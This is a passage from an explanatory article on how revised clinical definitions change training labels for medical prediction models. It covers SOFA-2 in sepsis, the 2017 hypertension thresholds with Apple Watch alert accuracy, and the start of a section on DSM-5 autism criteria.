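The choice of which cultures count as a sign of infection also affects the score. When Cohen and colleagues accepted cultures of other body fluids and tissues in addition to blood, AUROC fell by 1 to 4 points for every model and every reading. In the study behind Sepsis-3, Seymour and colleagues accepted cultures of blood, urine, spinal fluid and other body fluids. A team that restricts its labels to blood cultures uses a narrower rule than the one the task force tested, and can report a better score as a result.

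## SOFA-2, a new score inside unchanged sepsis criteria

The Sepsis-3 criteria require a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, as defined in a 1996 paper. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, by Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, introduced a new version of the score on October 29, 2025. A hospital that adopts it will diagnose sepsis in some patients who would not have met the criteria before and stop diagnosing it in others, although the wording of the criteria is unchanged. For anyone making training labels, this is a new version of the definition, because the labelling code now calculates the score differently from the same records.

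Nobody has settled whether "SOFA" in Sepsis-3 should now mean the new score. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* (Pei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SOFA-2's developers explicitly left that question open. MDCalc advises the many doctors who use its online calculator, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, not to replace the original score yet. If AI developers write only "Sepsis-3" in a paper, readers now can't tell which score was used to produce the labels.

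### What changed in the score

The 1996 SOFA score reflects the drugs and machines of its time. In *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure*, Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) describe how 60 experts redefined dysfunction for each organ and proposed new measurements. Ranzani's team then tested the proposals on 3.34 million patient records from nine countries. The new score kept the six organ systems and the 0 to 24 range. The experts had also hoped to score the gut and the immune system but found no suitable measurements for either.

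Three changes matter most for sepsis labels. The old thresholds in the table come from *The SOFA score* and MSD Manuals' *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, and the new ones come from Ranzani and colleagues. The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, so a lower number means worse lung function.

| | SOFA-1 (1996) | SOFA-2 (2025) |
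|---|---|---|
| Oxygen ratio for 1 point | Below 400 | 300 or less |
| Oxygen ratio for 2 points | Below 300 | 225 or less |
| If there is no arterial sample | No substitute in the original table | Pulse oximeter reading divided by oxygen fraction: 2 points at 250 or less |
| Low urine output | Under 500 mL a day: 3 points | Under 0.5 mL per kg per hour: 1 point after 6 hours, 2 points after 12 |
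| Norepinephrine, in micrograms per kg per minute | Up to 0.1: 3 points; more: 4 points | Up to 0.2: 2 points; up to 0.4: 3 points; more: 4 points |

The new oxygen thresholds are stricter. A PaO2/FiO2 ratio of 260 was worth two points, enough for sepsis by itself, and is now worth one. The pulse oximeter rule can raise scores, because it accepts a reading below 98% in place of an arterial sample. Many patients never have an arterial sample taken, and labelling code usually gives them zero points for the lungs. SOFA-2 also counts high-flow nasal oxygen and mask ventilation as advanced support, which a patient needs to score three or four points for the lungs.

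SOFA-1 uses the same urine cut-off for everybody, while SOFA-2 adjusts it for body weight. A patient of 100 kg who passes 1,000 mL a day scores no points under SOFA-1. That is about 42 mL an hour, below the new cut-off of 50 mL an hour for that weight, so the patient scores two points under SOFA-2 after 12 hours at this rate. For a patient of 40 kg, the new cut-off is 480 mL a day, slightly below the old one. Heavier patients are therefore more likely to gain a sepsis label under SOFA-2.

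Low doses of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, score fewer points under SOFA-2 than under SOFA-1. A patient whose score starts at zero still reaches the two-point rise required for sepsis. But a patient with low blood pressure already has one point under both versions, so starting a low dose raises the score by two points under SOFA-1 and only one under SOFA-2.

### One patient under both scores

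Suppose a 100 kg man has pneumonia. At noon, doctors put him on high-flow oxygen at 45%, and his pulse oximeter reads 94%, a ratio of 94 / 0.45 = 209. Nobody takes an arterial sample. He has passed 45 mL of urine an hour since 4 a.m., his blood pressure and blood tests are normal, and he is fully alert. At 8 p.m. his blood pressure falls and doctors start norepinephrine at 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute. Both scores count the drug once it has run for an hour.

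| Organ system | Noon, SOFA-1 | Noon, SOFA-2 | 9 p.m., SOFA-1 | 9 p.m., SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Kidneys | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Circulation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Brain, liver and clotting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sepsis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

He ends the day with sepsis under both scores, but the onset times are nine hours apart. An alert at 3 p.m. would come six hours before onset under SOFA-1 and three hours after it under SOFA-2. If he had recovered in the afternoon without needing norepinephrine, he would have had sepsis only under SOFA-2.

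An arterial blood sample at noon could have removed the disagreement. An oxygen pressure of 72 would have given a ratio of 160, which scores at least two points in both versions. But a patient whose only abnormality is an arterial ratio of 260 has sepsis under SOFA-1 and not under SOFA-2.

### Two scores on 74,615 patients

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied both scores to the same intensive care records. The records covered 74,615 adults with a suspected infection, drawn from a Boston hospital, a database covering 208 hospitals across the United States, and a hospital group in Amsterdam. The team calculated each score hourly and looked for a rise of two points from the patient's lowest score so far in the window from 48 hours before the suspected infection to 24 hours after it.

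| Sepsis under | Patients | Share of all patients | Died in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 33,701 | 45.17% | 15.63% |
| SOFA-2 only | 5,103 | 6.84% | 9.23% |
| SOFA-1 only | 2,646 | 3.54% | 8.31% |
| Neither | 33,165 | 44.45% | 6.71% |

The scores agreed on 89.62% of patients, so switching to SOFA-2 would change the label for more than 10%. The share with sepsis would rise only from 48.7% to 52.0%, because some patients would gain the label while others lost it. A hospital that monitored only its sepsis rate would therefore miss more than two-thirds of the label changes.

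The lung and kidney scores caused most of the disagreement. Among patients with sepsis only under SOFA-2, the lung score contributed in 43% to 62% of cases, depending on the database, and the kidney score in 32% to 57%. In the two American databases, more than half of this group qualified for the pulse oximeter substitute. The circulation score also mattered among patients with sepsis only under SOFA-1. Of those on norepinephrine, 54% to 74% were on doses low enough to fall from three points to two under SOFA-2.

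Patients in both discordant groups died more often than patients without sepsis under either score, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that each score identifies patients the other misses. The higher death rates show that these patients were sicker, but not that they had sepsis, since an infected patient's lungs may be failing for another reason. The death rates also do not favor one score over the other. In the American databases, 14.25% of the SOFA-2-only group and 13.95% of the SOFA-1-only group died in hospital, and the difference was not statistically significant. In Amsterdam, where the discordant groups were small, neither had significantly more deaths in intensive care than the patients without sepsis.

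Onset times changed more often than diagnoses. Among patients with sepsis under both scores, 61.24% met both sets of criteria within the same hour. SOFA-2 gave an earlier onset for 23.12% and a later one for 15.64%. The tendency toward earlier onset was clearest in Boston, while in Amsterdam earlier and later onsets were about equally common.

The team also trained models to predict death in intensive care among patients with sepsis, one set on hourly SOFA-1 scores and the other on SOFA-2 scores. The best SOFA-2 model had an AUROC of 0.736 in cross-validation, compared with 0.728 for SOFA-1. On the 208-hospital database, which the team had kept out of training, the AUROCs were 0.743 for SOFA-2 and 0.720 for SOFA-1. Neither difference was statistically significant.

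One weakness is how the team identified infections. Only 22 of the 208 hospitals had usable records of laboratory cultures, so for that database the team relied on infection codes and antibiotics. When they checked this method on the Boston records, 87.4% of the infections it identified also met the usual culture-based rule. The choice of infection rule may therefore change about as many labels as the choice of SOFA version. The main results held when the team repeated the analysis with cultures.

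### Why other hospitals get different answers

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a similar increase across 11,669 intensive care admissions at three Chinese hospitals, from 45.5% with sepsis under SOFA-1 to 49.0% under SOFA-2. Agreement between the two labels was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which implies that only about 5% of patients changed label, half the share in Zhu's study.

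In two other Chinese studies, fewer patients met the sepsis criteria under SOFA-2 than under SOFA-1. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, scored 516 emergency patients with suspected infection. Under SOFA-1, 269 had sepsis, and 249 of those still did under SOFA-2, with no new cases. Pei's team rescored 1,089 participants in a sepsis drug trial. Under SOFA-2, 2.2% fell below two points and nobody moved the other way.

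| Study | Patients | Sepsis under SOFA-1 | Sepsis under SOFA-2 | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Intensive care, suspected infection | 48.7% | 52.0% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Intensive care | 45.5% | 49.0% | about 4% | about 1% |
| Qin and colleagues | Emergency ward, suspected infection | 52.1% | 48.3% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Pei and colleagues | Trial participants with sepsis | 99.0% | 96.8% | 0% | 2.2% |

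How each team chose its patients explains much of this. Pei's participants had entered the trial because they already met Sepsis-3 under the old score, so SOFA-2 could add almost nobody. Qin's team excluded patients whose records lacked the measurements the scores need. That probably removed many patients who gain a label through the pulse oximeter rule, and left mainly the effect of the stricter oxygen thresholds. In their data, the number of patients with at least two points for the lungs fell from 142 to 87. Most of those patients kept their sepsis label because of points from other organs.

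Severity also affects how many labels change, because patients far above the two-point line can lose several points and keep the diagnosis. In *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*, 99% of infected intensive care patients had at least two SOFA-1 points when their infection began, so a new score can change few labels in such a group. Fewer than half of Zhu's patients had sepsis under SOFA-1, probably in part because the team measured the rise from each patient's lowest recent score. Under that rule, a patient who arrives with six points and stays at six has no rise, and many others are close to the two-point line.

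Studies of the total score disagree even more. In an American database, Ranzani and colleagues found that 40% of patients scored lower under SOFA-2 and 11% scored higher. Bai, Huang and Chen, in *Does the SOFA-2 score improve mortality prediction compared to SOFA-1*, found that 62.7% of 65,366 patients scored higher. Neither result shows how many sepsis labels change, because a patient whose score falls from nine to six is still above the sepsis threshold. Zhu's team used an earlier portion of the database Ranzani used and still found that more patients entered the sepsis group than left it.

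Treatment habits and record-keeping also affect the totals. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores in 134,528 admissions to 15 Japanese hospitals. The average rose only slightly, from 5.64 to 5.81, but individual patients' scores changed in both directions. Brain scores mostly rose, and one of the new rules gives a point to anyone who needs drugs for delirium, even if fully alert. Kidney scores rose for some patients and fell for others.

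Ono's team then compared patients who had the same SOFA-2 score but different SOFA-1 scores. Where SOFA-1 was at least two points higher than SOFA-2, 9.0% of patients died in intensive care, compared with 5.0% where it was at least two points lower. Among patients with the same SOFA-1 score, deaths were more common in those with higher SOFA-2 scores. The team reasonably concludes that the scores complement each other, though any two imperfect measures of the same illness would show some of this pattern.

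### What a model trained on SOFA-1 labels would face

By Zhu's counts, a model that reproduced the SOFA-1 labels perfectly would catch 87% of sepsis cases under SOFA-2, and 93% of the patients it flagged would have sepsis by the same standard. A real model also makes errors in predicting the SOFA-1 labels, and some of those could happen to match the SOFA-2 labels.

Switching to SOFA-2 could do more harm to a model that predicts when sepsis will begin. Of the 41,450 patients with sepsis under at least one score, about half are affected, with 7,749 changing diagnosis and about 13,100 keeping the diagnosis but changing onset time. Many of the time changes may be too small to matter for a warning a day ahead, since even a shift into the next hour counts as a change. But a small shift can still affect whether a patient is excluded under a rule such as the four-hour one in Cohen and colleagues'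 experiment.

None of these comparisons tested a model that predicts the onset of sepsis. Zhu's models predict death among patients who already have sepsis, and the other studies compare how well the scores themselves predict death. The closest evidence is still Rahmani and colleagues' simulation, in which old labels barely affected the ranking of patients. That simulation left out first-day sepsis, so it offers limited reassurance about intensive care, where organ failure often begins early.

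The errors would also affect some patients more than others. A model trained on SOFA-1 labels has learned to treat many patients without an arterial sample as free of lung failure, and heavy patients with moderately low urine output as free of kidney failure. New labels alone may not fix this if the model's inputs omit body weight, hourly urine output or the oxygen fraction. Even a recorded oxygen fraction can be unreliable. Ryoo (2025) points out in an editorial, *Updated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, that the oxygen a struggling emergency patient actually receives depends on the device.

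Some models, including Zhu's, also take the SOFA score as an input. If a hospital updates its SOFA calculator without retraining such a model, the model will receive a lower score than before for an equally ill patient on a low dose of norepinephrine.

### Whether to run both scores

Zhu and colleagues recommend that hospitals calculate and report both SOFA-1 and SOFA-2 until experts agree on updated sepsis criteria, mainly because dropping SOFA-1 now would remove the sepsis diagnosis from patients who die more often than those without sepsis. Reporting both scores would also keep new records comparable with old ones.

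Other researchers see less need for a transition. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two-point threshold may not need recalibrating for SOFA-2, partly because deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly between patients who had sepsis under SOFA-1 and those who had it under SOFA-2. This is weak evidence, because the two groups are mostly the same people. Pei's team argues that SOFA-2 may replace SOFA-1 in sepsis because it fits current practice better and predicts death about equally well.

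Doctors need one answer, which is the practical objection to running both scores. If either score were enough for a diagnosis, 55.6% of Zhu's patients would have sepsis, 14% more people than under SOFA-1 alone. Requiring both would lower the share to 45.2%, less than under either score alone. Without a rule for combining the two results, whoever is on duty would have to decide which patients have sepsis.

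These drawbacks arise mainly at the bedside. A developer can easily store two labels for each patient, provided the records contain the measurements, then count the patients whose labels differ and check how the model handles them. Running both scores is therefore easier to justify for training data and monitoring than for diagnosis on the ward.

No new definition of sepsis appears to have been announced by early December 2026, and the length of any transition depends on when one arrives. In June 2026, Sainaghi, Rizzi and colleagues (2026) still gave Sepsis-3 as the current definition. The international treatment guidelines in SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) contain 129 statements on managing the disease.

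## High blood pressure, where only the threshold moved

A blood pressure reading gives systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure, when it relaxes between beats, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A patient has high blood pressure, or hypertension, if either pressure is repeatedly at or above its threshold. On November 13, 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the thresholds from 140/90 to 130/80. This revision kept the same two measurements and changed only their thresholds, whereas Sepsis-3 and SOFA-2 changed which measurements count and how to score them.

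Anyone who meets the old threshold also meets the new one, so the revision only added patients. The share of patients whose label changed therefore equals the rise in prevalence. Label changes in opposite directions can't cancel out and go unnoticed, as they can with SOFA-2.

### Several official thresholds at once

In *Potential U.S. Population Impact of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart*, Muntner, Carey and colleagues (2017) made the original estimate of how many people the change would affect. They applied the new rule to a national health survey from 2011 to 2014. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* reports that this raised the prevalence of high blood pressure among American adults from 31.9% to 45.6%, which means about one adult in seven gained the diagnosis.

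The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. *Implementation of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Guidelines* explains that the guidelines recommend drugs for everyone at 140/90 or above, but between the two thresholds only for people with cardiovascular disease or a ten-year risk of at least 10%.

Most guidelines worldwide kept the old threshold. *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines* found that 44 of the 46 guidelines that gave a threshold used 140/90. The exceptions were the American guideline and a 2014 Egyptian guideline, which used 150/95.

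Newer guidelines have not closed the gap. The European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Clinical Practice Guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure* (2024) kept the threshold at 140/90 but added a category called "elevated" blood pressure. The American guideline of 2025 kept 130/80. It also replaced the equation doctors use to estimate a patient's cardiovascular risk, according to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025). In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) last updated its guidance, *Hypertension in adults* (2019), in February 2026. NICE requires a second measurement outside the clinic for diagnosis, according to a summary by Diabetes on the Net.

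| Guidance | Threshold for hypertension | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| American (2017 and 2025) | 130/80 | Treatment goal for all adults is below 130/80 |
| European (2024) | 140/90 in the clinic | "Elevated" from 120/70; drugs from 130/80 if cardiovascular risk is high and three months of lifestyle changes have not been enough |
| UK (NICE) | 140/90 in the clinic and an average of 135/85 at home or on a daytime monitor | No hypertension |

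A man whose clinic readings average 134/78 has hypertension in Chicago, elevated blood pressure in Madrid and neither diagnosis in London. A developer who sells one model in all three cities has to handle three definitions, even when none of them is being revised.

### The case for 130/80 and the case against it

Cardiovascular risk rises gradually with blood pressure, with no natural break at 140. *Leveraging Electronic Health Records to Construct a Phenotype for Hypertension Surveillance* cites evidence that a 5 mmHg drop in systolic pressure is associated with a 10% lower risk of major cardiovascular events. The American panel also drew on SPRINT, a large trial in which patients treated to a systolic target below 120 had fewer such events than those with a target below 140.

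The global comparison included 27 guidelines published from 2016 onward. Fourteen of them discussed the same trial's results, but only the American guideline lowered its threshold because of them. A trial of treatment targets can show that more intensive treatment helps certain patients, but it does not settle where a diagnosis should begin for everyone else.

*Potential Cardiovascular Disease Events Prevented with Adoption of the 2017 American College* (Bress, Colantonio and colleagues, 2019) estimates that if Americans reached and kept the 2017 treatment goals, they would have about 3.0 million fewer cardiovascular events over ten years (range 1.1 to 5.1 million) than at their current blood pressures. They would also have nearly 3.3 million more serious adverse events from treatment. Most of the benefit would come from reaching the older 2003 goals, because fully meeting those would leave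 only about 0.5 million more cardiovascular events than fully meeting the 2017 goals.

Critics worry mainly about overdiagnosis. *Deconstructing the ACC/AHA recommendations* (Meszaros, 2018) reports an analysis in which more than half of Americans aged 45 to 75 would have hypertension under the new rule. Most of the newly diagnosed get advice about diet and exercise, which they could have received without a diagnosis. Supporters can reply that people may take the advice more seriously with one.

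Measurement error strengthens the critics' case. The chairs of the European panel point out that readings in routine practice can be 5 to 10 mmHg higher than under research conditions. A person who would measure 125 in a trial might therefore measure 132 in a busy clinic, enough for a diagnosis in the United States. The old and new systolic thresholds are only 10 mmHg apart, so an error of this size could account for many of the new cases.

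### Relabelling by comparison

A developer does not have to decide who is right, because the stored readings can produce labels for every threshold. If S is a patient's average systolic pressure and D the average diastolic pressure, the two versions of the rule are:

- **Old label:** yes if S ≥ 140 or D ≥ 90
- **New label:** yes if S ≥ 130 or D ≥ 80

The developer changes two numbers in the labelling code and runs it again on the old records. No doctor has to review a chart, and every label in the training set then follows the same definition, which avoids the mixed labels that may have hurt the retrained sepsis model. Sepsis labels are harder to redo because the new score may need a urine volume or an oxygen fraction that nobody recorded. The new blood pressure rule uses the same measurements as the old one, so the same records can be relabelled now, and again if a panel later chooses 125/75.

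### One prediction read at two thresholds

A model that predicts the blood pressure itself may not need retraining at all. Suppose a model predicts a patient's average systolic pressure a year from now as m, with errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation s. The chance that the pressure will be at or above a threshold t is

P(S ≥ t) = 1 − Φ((t − m) / s)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. For a patient with m = 134 and s = 8, the threshold of 140 is 0.75 standard deviations above the prediction, which gives a chance of 23%. The threshold of 130 is half a standard deviation below it, which gives 69%. The table adds three more invented patients.

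| Patient | Predicted systolic pressure | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of 140 or more | Chance of 130 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 122 | 8 | 1% | 16% |
| B | 134 | 8 | 23% | 69% |
| C | 146 | 8 | 77% | 98% |
| D | 128 | 16 | 23% | 45% |

A yes/no model trained on the old labels gives only the fourth column. It assigns 23% to both B and D, although their chances under the new rule are 69% and 45%. D's pressure varies more from visit to visit, so D reaches 140 as often as B despite a lower average. The last column can't be calculated from the fourth, because patients with the same score can have different chances under the new rule. Lowering the cut-off for an alert would flag B and D together.

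If the error were 8 for every patient, the conversion would work. A risk of 23% at 140 would always mean a predicted pressure of 134, and therefore a risk of 69% at 130. Patients would also rank in the same order at both thresholds, so an old yes/no model could keep a respectable AUROC after the revision even though its predicted risks were far too low.

The numerical model also has weaknesses. Its probabilities are accurate only if its stated error is right. If the true standard deviation for B is 12 instead of 8, the chances are 31% and 63%, so the developer should check calibration at each threshold separately. The model also has to predict diastolic pressure, since a patient at 124/84 has hypertension under the new rule because of diastolic pressure alone. It has to estimate how systolic and diastolic pressure vary together, because many patients have both high and adding the two chances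 would count them twice.

### Labels that follow doctors' habits

Changing the threshold in the labelling code does nothing to labels taken from diagnosis codes or prescriptions, which record what a doctor decided.

At the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, He and colleagues compared the possible sources of the label in the 2019 records of 11 million American adults. For a label based on readings, they required high values on at least two days.

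| Rule | Patients with the label | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis code | 3,248,085 | 29.4% |
| At least one blood pressure drug | 4,257,341 | 38.6% |
| Two readings of 140/90 or more | 1,103,481 | 10.0% |
| Two readings of 130/80 or more | 2,852,563 | 25.9% |
| Any of the three, with readings at 140/90 | 4,851,279 | 44.0% |
| Any of the three, with readings at 130/80 | 5,569,867 | 50.5% |

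Moving the threshold multiplies the number of patients labeled as having high blood pressure from their readings by 2.6. The number who meet at least one of the three criteria (readings, diagnosis codes or prescriptions) grows by only 15%, because codes and prescriptions already cover many of the added patients. Of the patients who met at least one criterion at 130/80, only 25.5% met all three, and 41.7% had no diagnosis code. Some of those without a code may have had an older diagnosis that the 2019 records missed, and some took blood pressure drugs for another condition, such as heart failure.

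Doctors can also enter diagnosis codes late. Lu, Brush and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Hypertension Diagnosis and Its Association With Cardiovascular Treatment and Outcomes*, studied 311,743 patients of a health system in Virginia and North Carolina who met even the old criteria, with two consecutive readings of at least 140/90 taken a month or more apart. Doctors entered the diagnosis after the second high reading for 14.6% of them, and most of these delays were longer than a year. Another 30% had no diagnosis within five years.

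The team used 140/90 for the whole period from 2010 to 2021 "to align with the coding practices" of the time. They therefore judged that doctors there were still coding by the old threshold four years after the guideline changed.

*Delays in hypertension diagnosis persist despite records of high BP measurement* (MIMS, 2026) describes an Iowa study that followed patients who had a reading of at least 130/80 between 2016 and 2022 but no diagnosis at the start. Only 14% had a diagnosis after 12 months, and 75% still had none after five years. These figures overstate the lag, because a single high reading is not enough for a diagnosis and nearly two of the seven years came before the new guideline. Still, a developer would be badly wrong to assume that diagnosis codes switched to the 130/80 threshold in November 2017.

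A training set of codes from 2014 to 2022 therefore has mixed labels with no clear date of change. The developer can label patients from their blood pressure readings instead, but only if those readings were recorded. He and colleagues had to exclude 20% of otherwise eligible patients because their records lacked a systolic and a diastolic reading from the same day.

### Models trained on codes and prescriptions

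Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, built a model from the health records of nearly the whole population of Maine. They labeled a patient positive if a doctor entered a code for hypertension in the following year, and their rule included no blood pressure threshold. They trained the model on 823,627 people, using records from 2013 and diagnoses from 2014, then tested it on 680,810 people one year later, where it reached an AUROC of 0.870. Among the 41,329 people with the highest risk scores, 51% received a diagnosis within a year, compared with 1.2% in the lowest-risk group.

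The paper came out eleven weeks after the American threshold changed, when the model was already in use in Maine. All the model's labels reflect how doctors coded hypertension under the old guideline. The change also affects one of its strongest predictors, a code for "prehypertension", which covered readings from 120/80 to 139/89 under the old guideline. The 2017 revision reclassified the upper part of that range as hypertension, so a patient who would once have been coded with a warning sign of the disease could now be diagnosed with the disease itself.

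*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues, 2026) followed 13,519 men for ten years and counted a man as a case when a pharmacy first dispensed him a blood pressure drug. There were 1,310 cases. The best model had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with about 0.70 for age and body mass index alone. Most of the improvement came from diabetes indicators and from whether a family doctor had put the man on a formal care plan. Men with such plans are sicker, but they also see doctors more often, so the model probably predicts access to treatment as well as disease.

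European developers have made similar choices. *Predicting new cases of hypertension in Swedish primary care* used diagnoses recorded from 2010 to 2019. The Finnish study *Value of Multiomics Over Clinical Risk Factors in Hypertension Prediction* combined hospital codes with drug purchases.

| Model | Source of the label | Pressure threshold in the label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, next year | Diagnosis codes | None | 0.870 |
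| Australian men, next ten years | First blood pressure drug | None | 0.771 |
| Stockholm, next three years | Diagnosis codes | None | About 0.75 |

None of these scores shows how well a model finds people above 130/80.

No study appears to have tested a hypertension model on labels from before and after the 2017 change. Anyone with the Maine records could do this easily if the records include blood pressure readings. For now, the best guess is that a model trained on diagnosis codes would lose little accuracy on slightly newer codes, because doctors were slow to adopt the new threshold. The model could do much worse if the labels came from readings with a 130/80 cutoff, which would be a fairer test of whether it finds the disease as the guideline now defines it.

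### Home readings and treated patients

Even a database that stores blood pressure readings can give wrong labels if it does not record where each reading was taken. Many people have higher blood pressure in a clinic than at home, so the UK rule sets the threshold at 140/90 for clinic readings and 135/85 for home readings. A stored reading of 137/84 therefore counts as high only if it was taken at home. A hospital that starts importing readings from patients' home monitors needs to compare them with the home threshold, or its labels will change even though the definition has not.

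Treatment causes a larger problem. A patient whose blood pressure drugs work may have a reading of 124/76, which is below the American, European and British thresholds for hypertension. In He and colleagues' data, the latest reading was below 140/90 for 66.5% of the patients with a diagnosis code and below 130/80 for 30.8%. Relabelling patients only by comparing their readings with a threshold would miss many such patients. National surveys avoid this by counting anyone who takes a blood pressure drug as a case, but then the labels again depend on doctors' decisions.

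A model that predicts the pressure itself has the same difficulty, because it learns treated patients' pressures as they are under treatment. If the revision leads doctors to treat more people at 135, later records will show lower pressures for people who would once have stayed at 135. A developer can train only on untreated patients, but this leaves out many of the sickest patients. Another option is to predict a combined outcome of high pressure or treatment, though that outcome depends partly on doctors' decisions to treat.

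### Apple's hypertension alerts

In September 2025, Apple released a watch feature that warns wearers of possible hypertension. Apple (2025) explains how it works in a validation paper. About every two hours, while the wearer sits still, the watch's optical sensor records 60 seconds of the pulse. A neural network extracts patterns from the signal, and simpler models trained with readings from home blood pressure cuffs turn the patterns into a risk score. The watch averages the scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a fixed cut-off, but it never shows the wearer a predicted pressure.

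Apple tested the feature on people with no earlier diagnosis, who measured their blood pressure at home twice a day for 30 days. Of 2,229 participants, 1,863 provided enough data. Apple counted an average of 130/80 or more as hypertension, following the 2017 American guideline, which uses that threshold both at home and in the clinic. The alert had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%, so about 59% of people with undiagnosed hypertension would get no warning, and about 8% of people without it would get a false one (University of Utah Health, 2026).

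Apple also broke the results down by average home pressure, which makes it possible to read them at the British home threshold of 135/85.

| Average home pressure | Participants | Received an alert | Hypertension at 130/80 | Hypertension at 135/85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 120/80 | 970 | 46 (4.7%) | no | no |
| Systolic 120–129, diastolic below 80 | 308 | 53 (17.2%) | no | no |
| From 130/80 up to 135/85 | 304 | 90 (29.6%) | yes | no |
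| 135/85 or more | 281 | 151 (53.7%) | yes | yes |

At 135/85, sensitivity rises to 53.7% and specificity falls to 88.1%. The same 340 people receive alerts, but the alert is correct for 151 of them instead of 241, so precision falls from 71% to 44%. Most of this drop occurs because only 15% of participants have hypertension under the stricter rule, instead of 31%. The likelihood ratio changes less. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives a ratio of 5.35 at 130/80, meaning that people with hypertension are 5.35 times as likely to get an alert as people without it. Apple's counts give 4.5 at 135/85. Precision would also differ among ordinary buyers, because Apple deliberately recruited some participants at high risk.

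Apple sells the watch in many countries that do not use the American threshold. MacRumors' *Apple Watch's New High Blood Pressure Detection Feature Now Available* (2025) reported that the feature was authorized in the European Union at launch, and iThinkDifferent's *Apple Watch hypertension notifications availability by country* lists the UK and nearly all EU members. By January 2026 it was available in 170 countries and regions, according to 9to5Mac. Apple's paper describes one algorithm with one cut-off and reports that the study supported applications to regulators around the world.

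A British woman who gets an alert might then measure an average of 132/82 at home. The alert would be correct by the standard Apple used in its study, but she would not have hypertension by NICE's standard.

The harm from such a case is probably small. The alert tells people to check their pressure with a cuff and see a doctor, and a European doctor might well advise someone at 132/82 to exercise more. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025) notes that the American guideline warns against relying on smartwatches for accurate readings, so a cuff measurement is necessary in any country. But a British doctor who assumes the published precision or specificity applies to NICE's definition will get more false alarms than she expects.

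Apple's Health app already stores cuff readings as numbers and can classify them by American or European guidelines. The alert is a yes or no, so neither the wearer nor her doctor can convert it to a different threshold. Apple has the risk scores and cuff readings from its study, so it could choose a second cut-off to suit 135/85, subject to the rules for changing an authorized device.

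## Autism and the DSM, where old labels cannot be recalculated

A clinician diagnoses autism by observing the child, interviewing the parents and comparing the findings with the criteria in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. When the association rewrote the autism criteria in 2013, somebody had to reread each child's file or see the child again to update the old diagnosis, whereas a developer can update old blood pressure diagnoses by changing two thresholds.

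### Three diagnoses become one

The fourth edition of the manual (DSM-IV, 1994) and its later text revision (DSM-IV-TR) split autism into several disorders. Autistic disorder was the best known. Asperger's disorder covered people with similar social difficulties but no marked delay in language. People with some autistic features who met neither set of criteria could be diagnosed with pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified (PDD-NOS). The fifth edition, DSM-5, merged all three into autism spectrum disorder, which clinicians grade by how much support a person needs.

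According to *DSM-5 and autism spectrum disorders (ASDs)*, clinicians assigned the old categories inconsistently, children in different categories had similar core symptoms, and a child's category did not predict well how the child would fare later.

Baio, Wiggins and colleagues set out both lists of criteria in *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* (2018), a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

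| | Autistic disorder (DSM-IV-TR) | Autism spectrum disorder (DSM-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of symptoms | Social; communication; restricted or repetitive behavior | Social communication; restricted or repetitive behavior |
| Number required | Six of 12, with at least two social, one communication and one restricted or repetitive | All three social communication criteria and at least two of the other four |
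| Unusual response to sounds, textures and other sensations | Not among the 12 | One of the four restricted or repetitive criteria |

Under DSM-IV, 2,027 different combinations of symptoms meet the criteria for autistic disorder. Only 11 meet the DSM-5 criteria, which require all three social criteria and at least two of the other four. The comparison exaggerates the narrowing somewhat, since each DSM-5 criterion covers a wider range of behavior. But DSM-IV also had PDD-NOS for children who didn't meet the criteria for autistic disorder. For example, a hypothetical seven-year-old boy can't keep up a conversation or make friends and talks constantly about trains, but his eye contact and gestures are normal. He could have been diagnosed with PDD-NOS in 2012. Under DSM-5, he is one social criterion and one repetitive behavior short of an autism diagnosis.

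### Who kept the diagnosis

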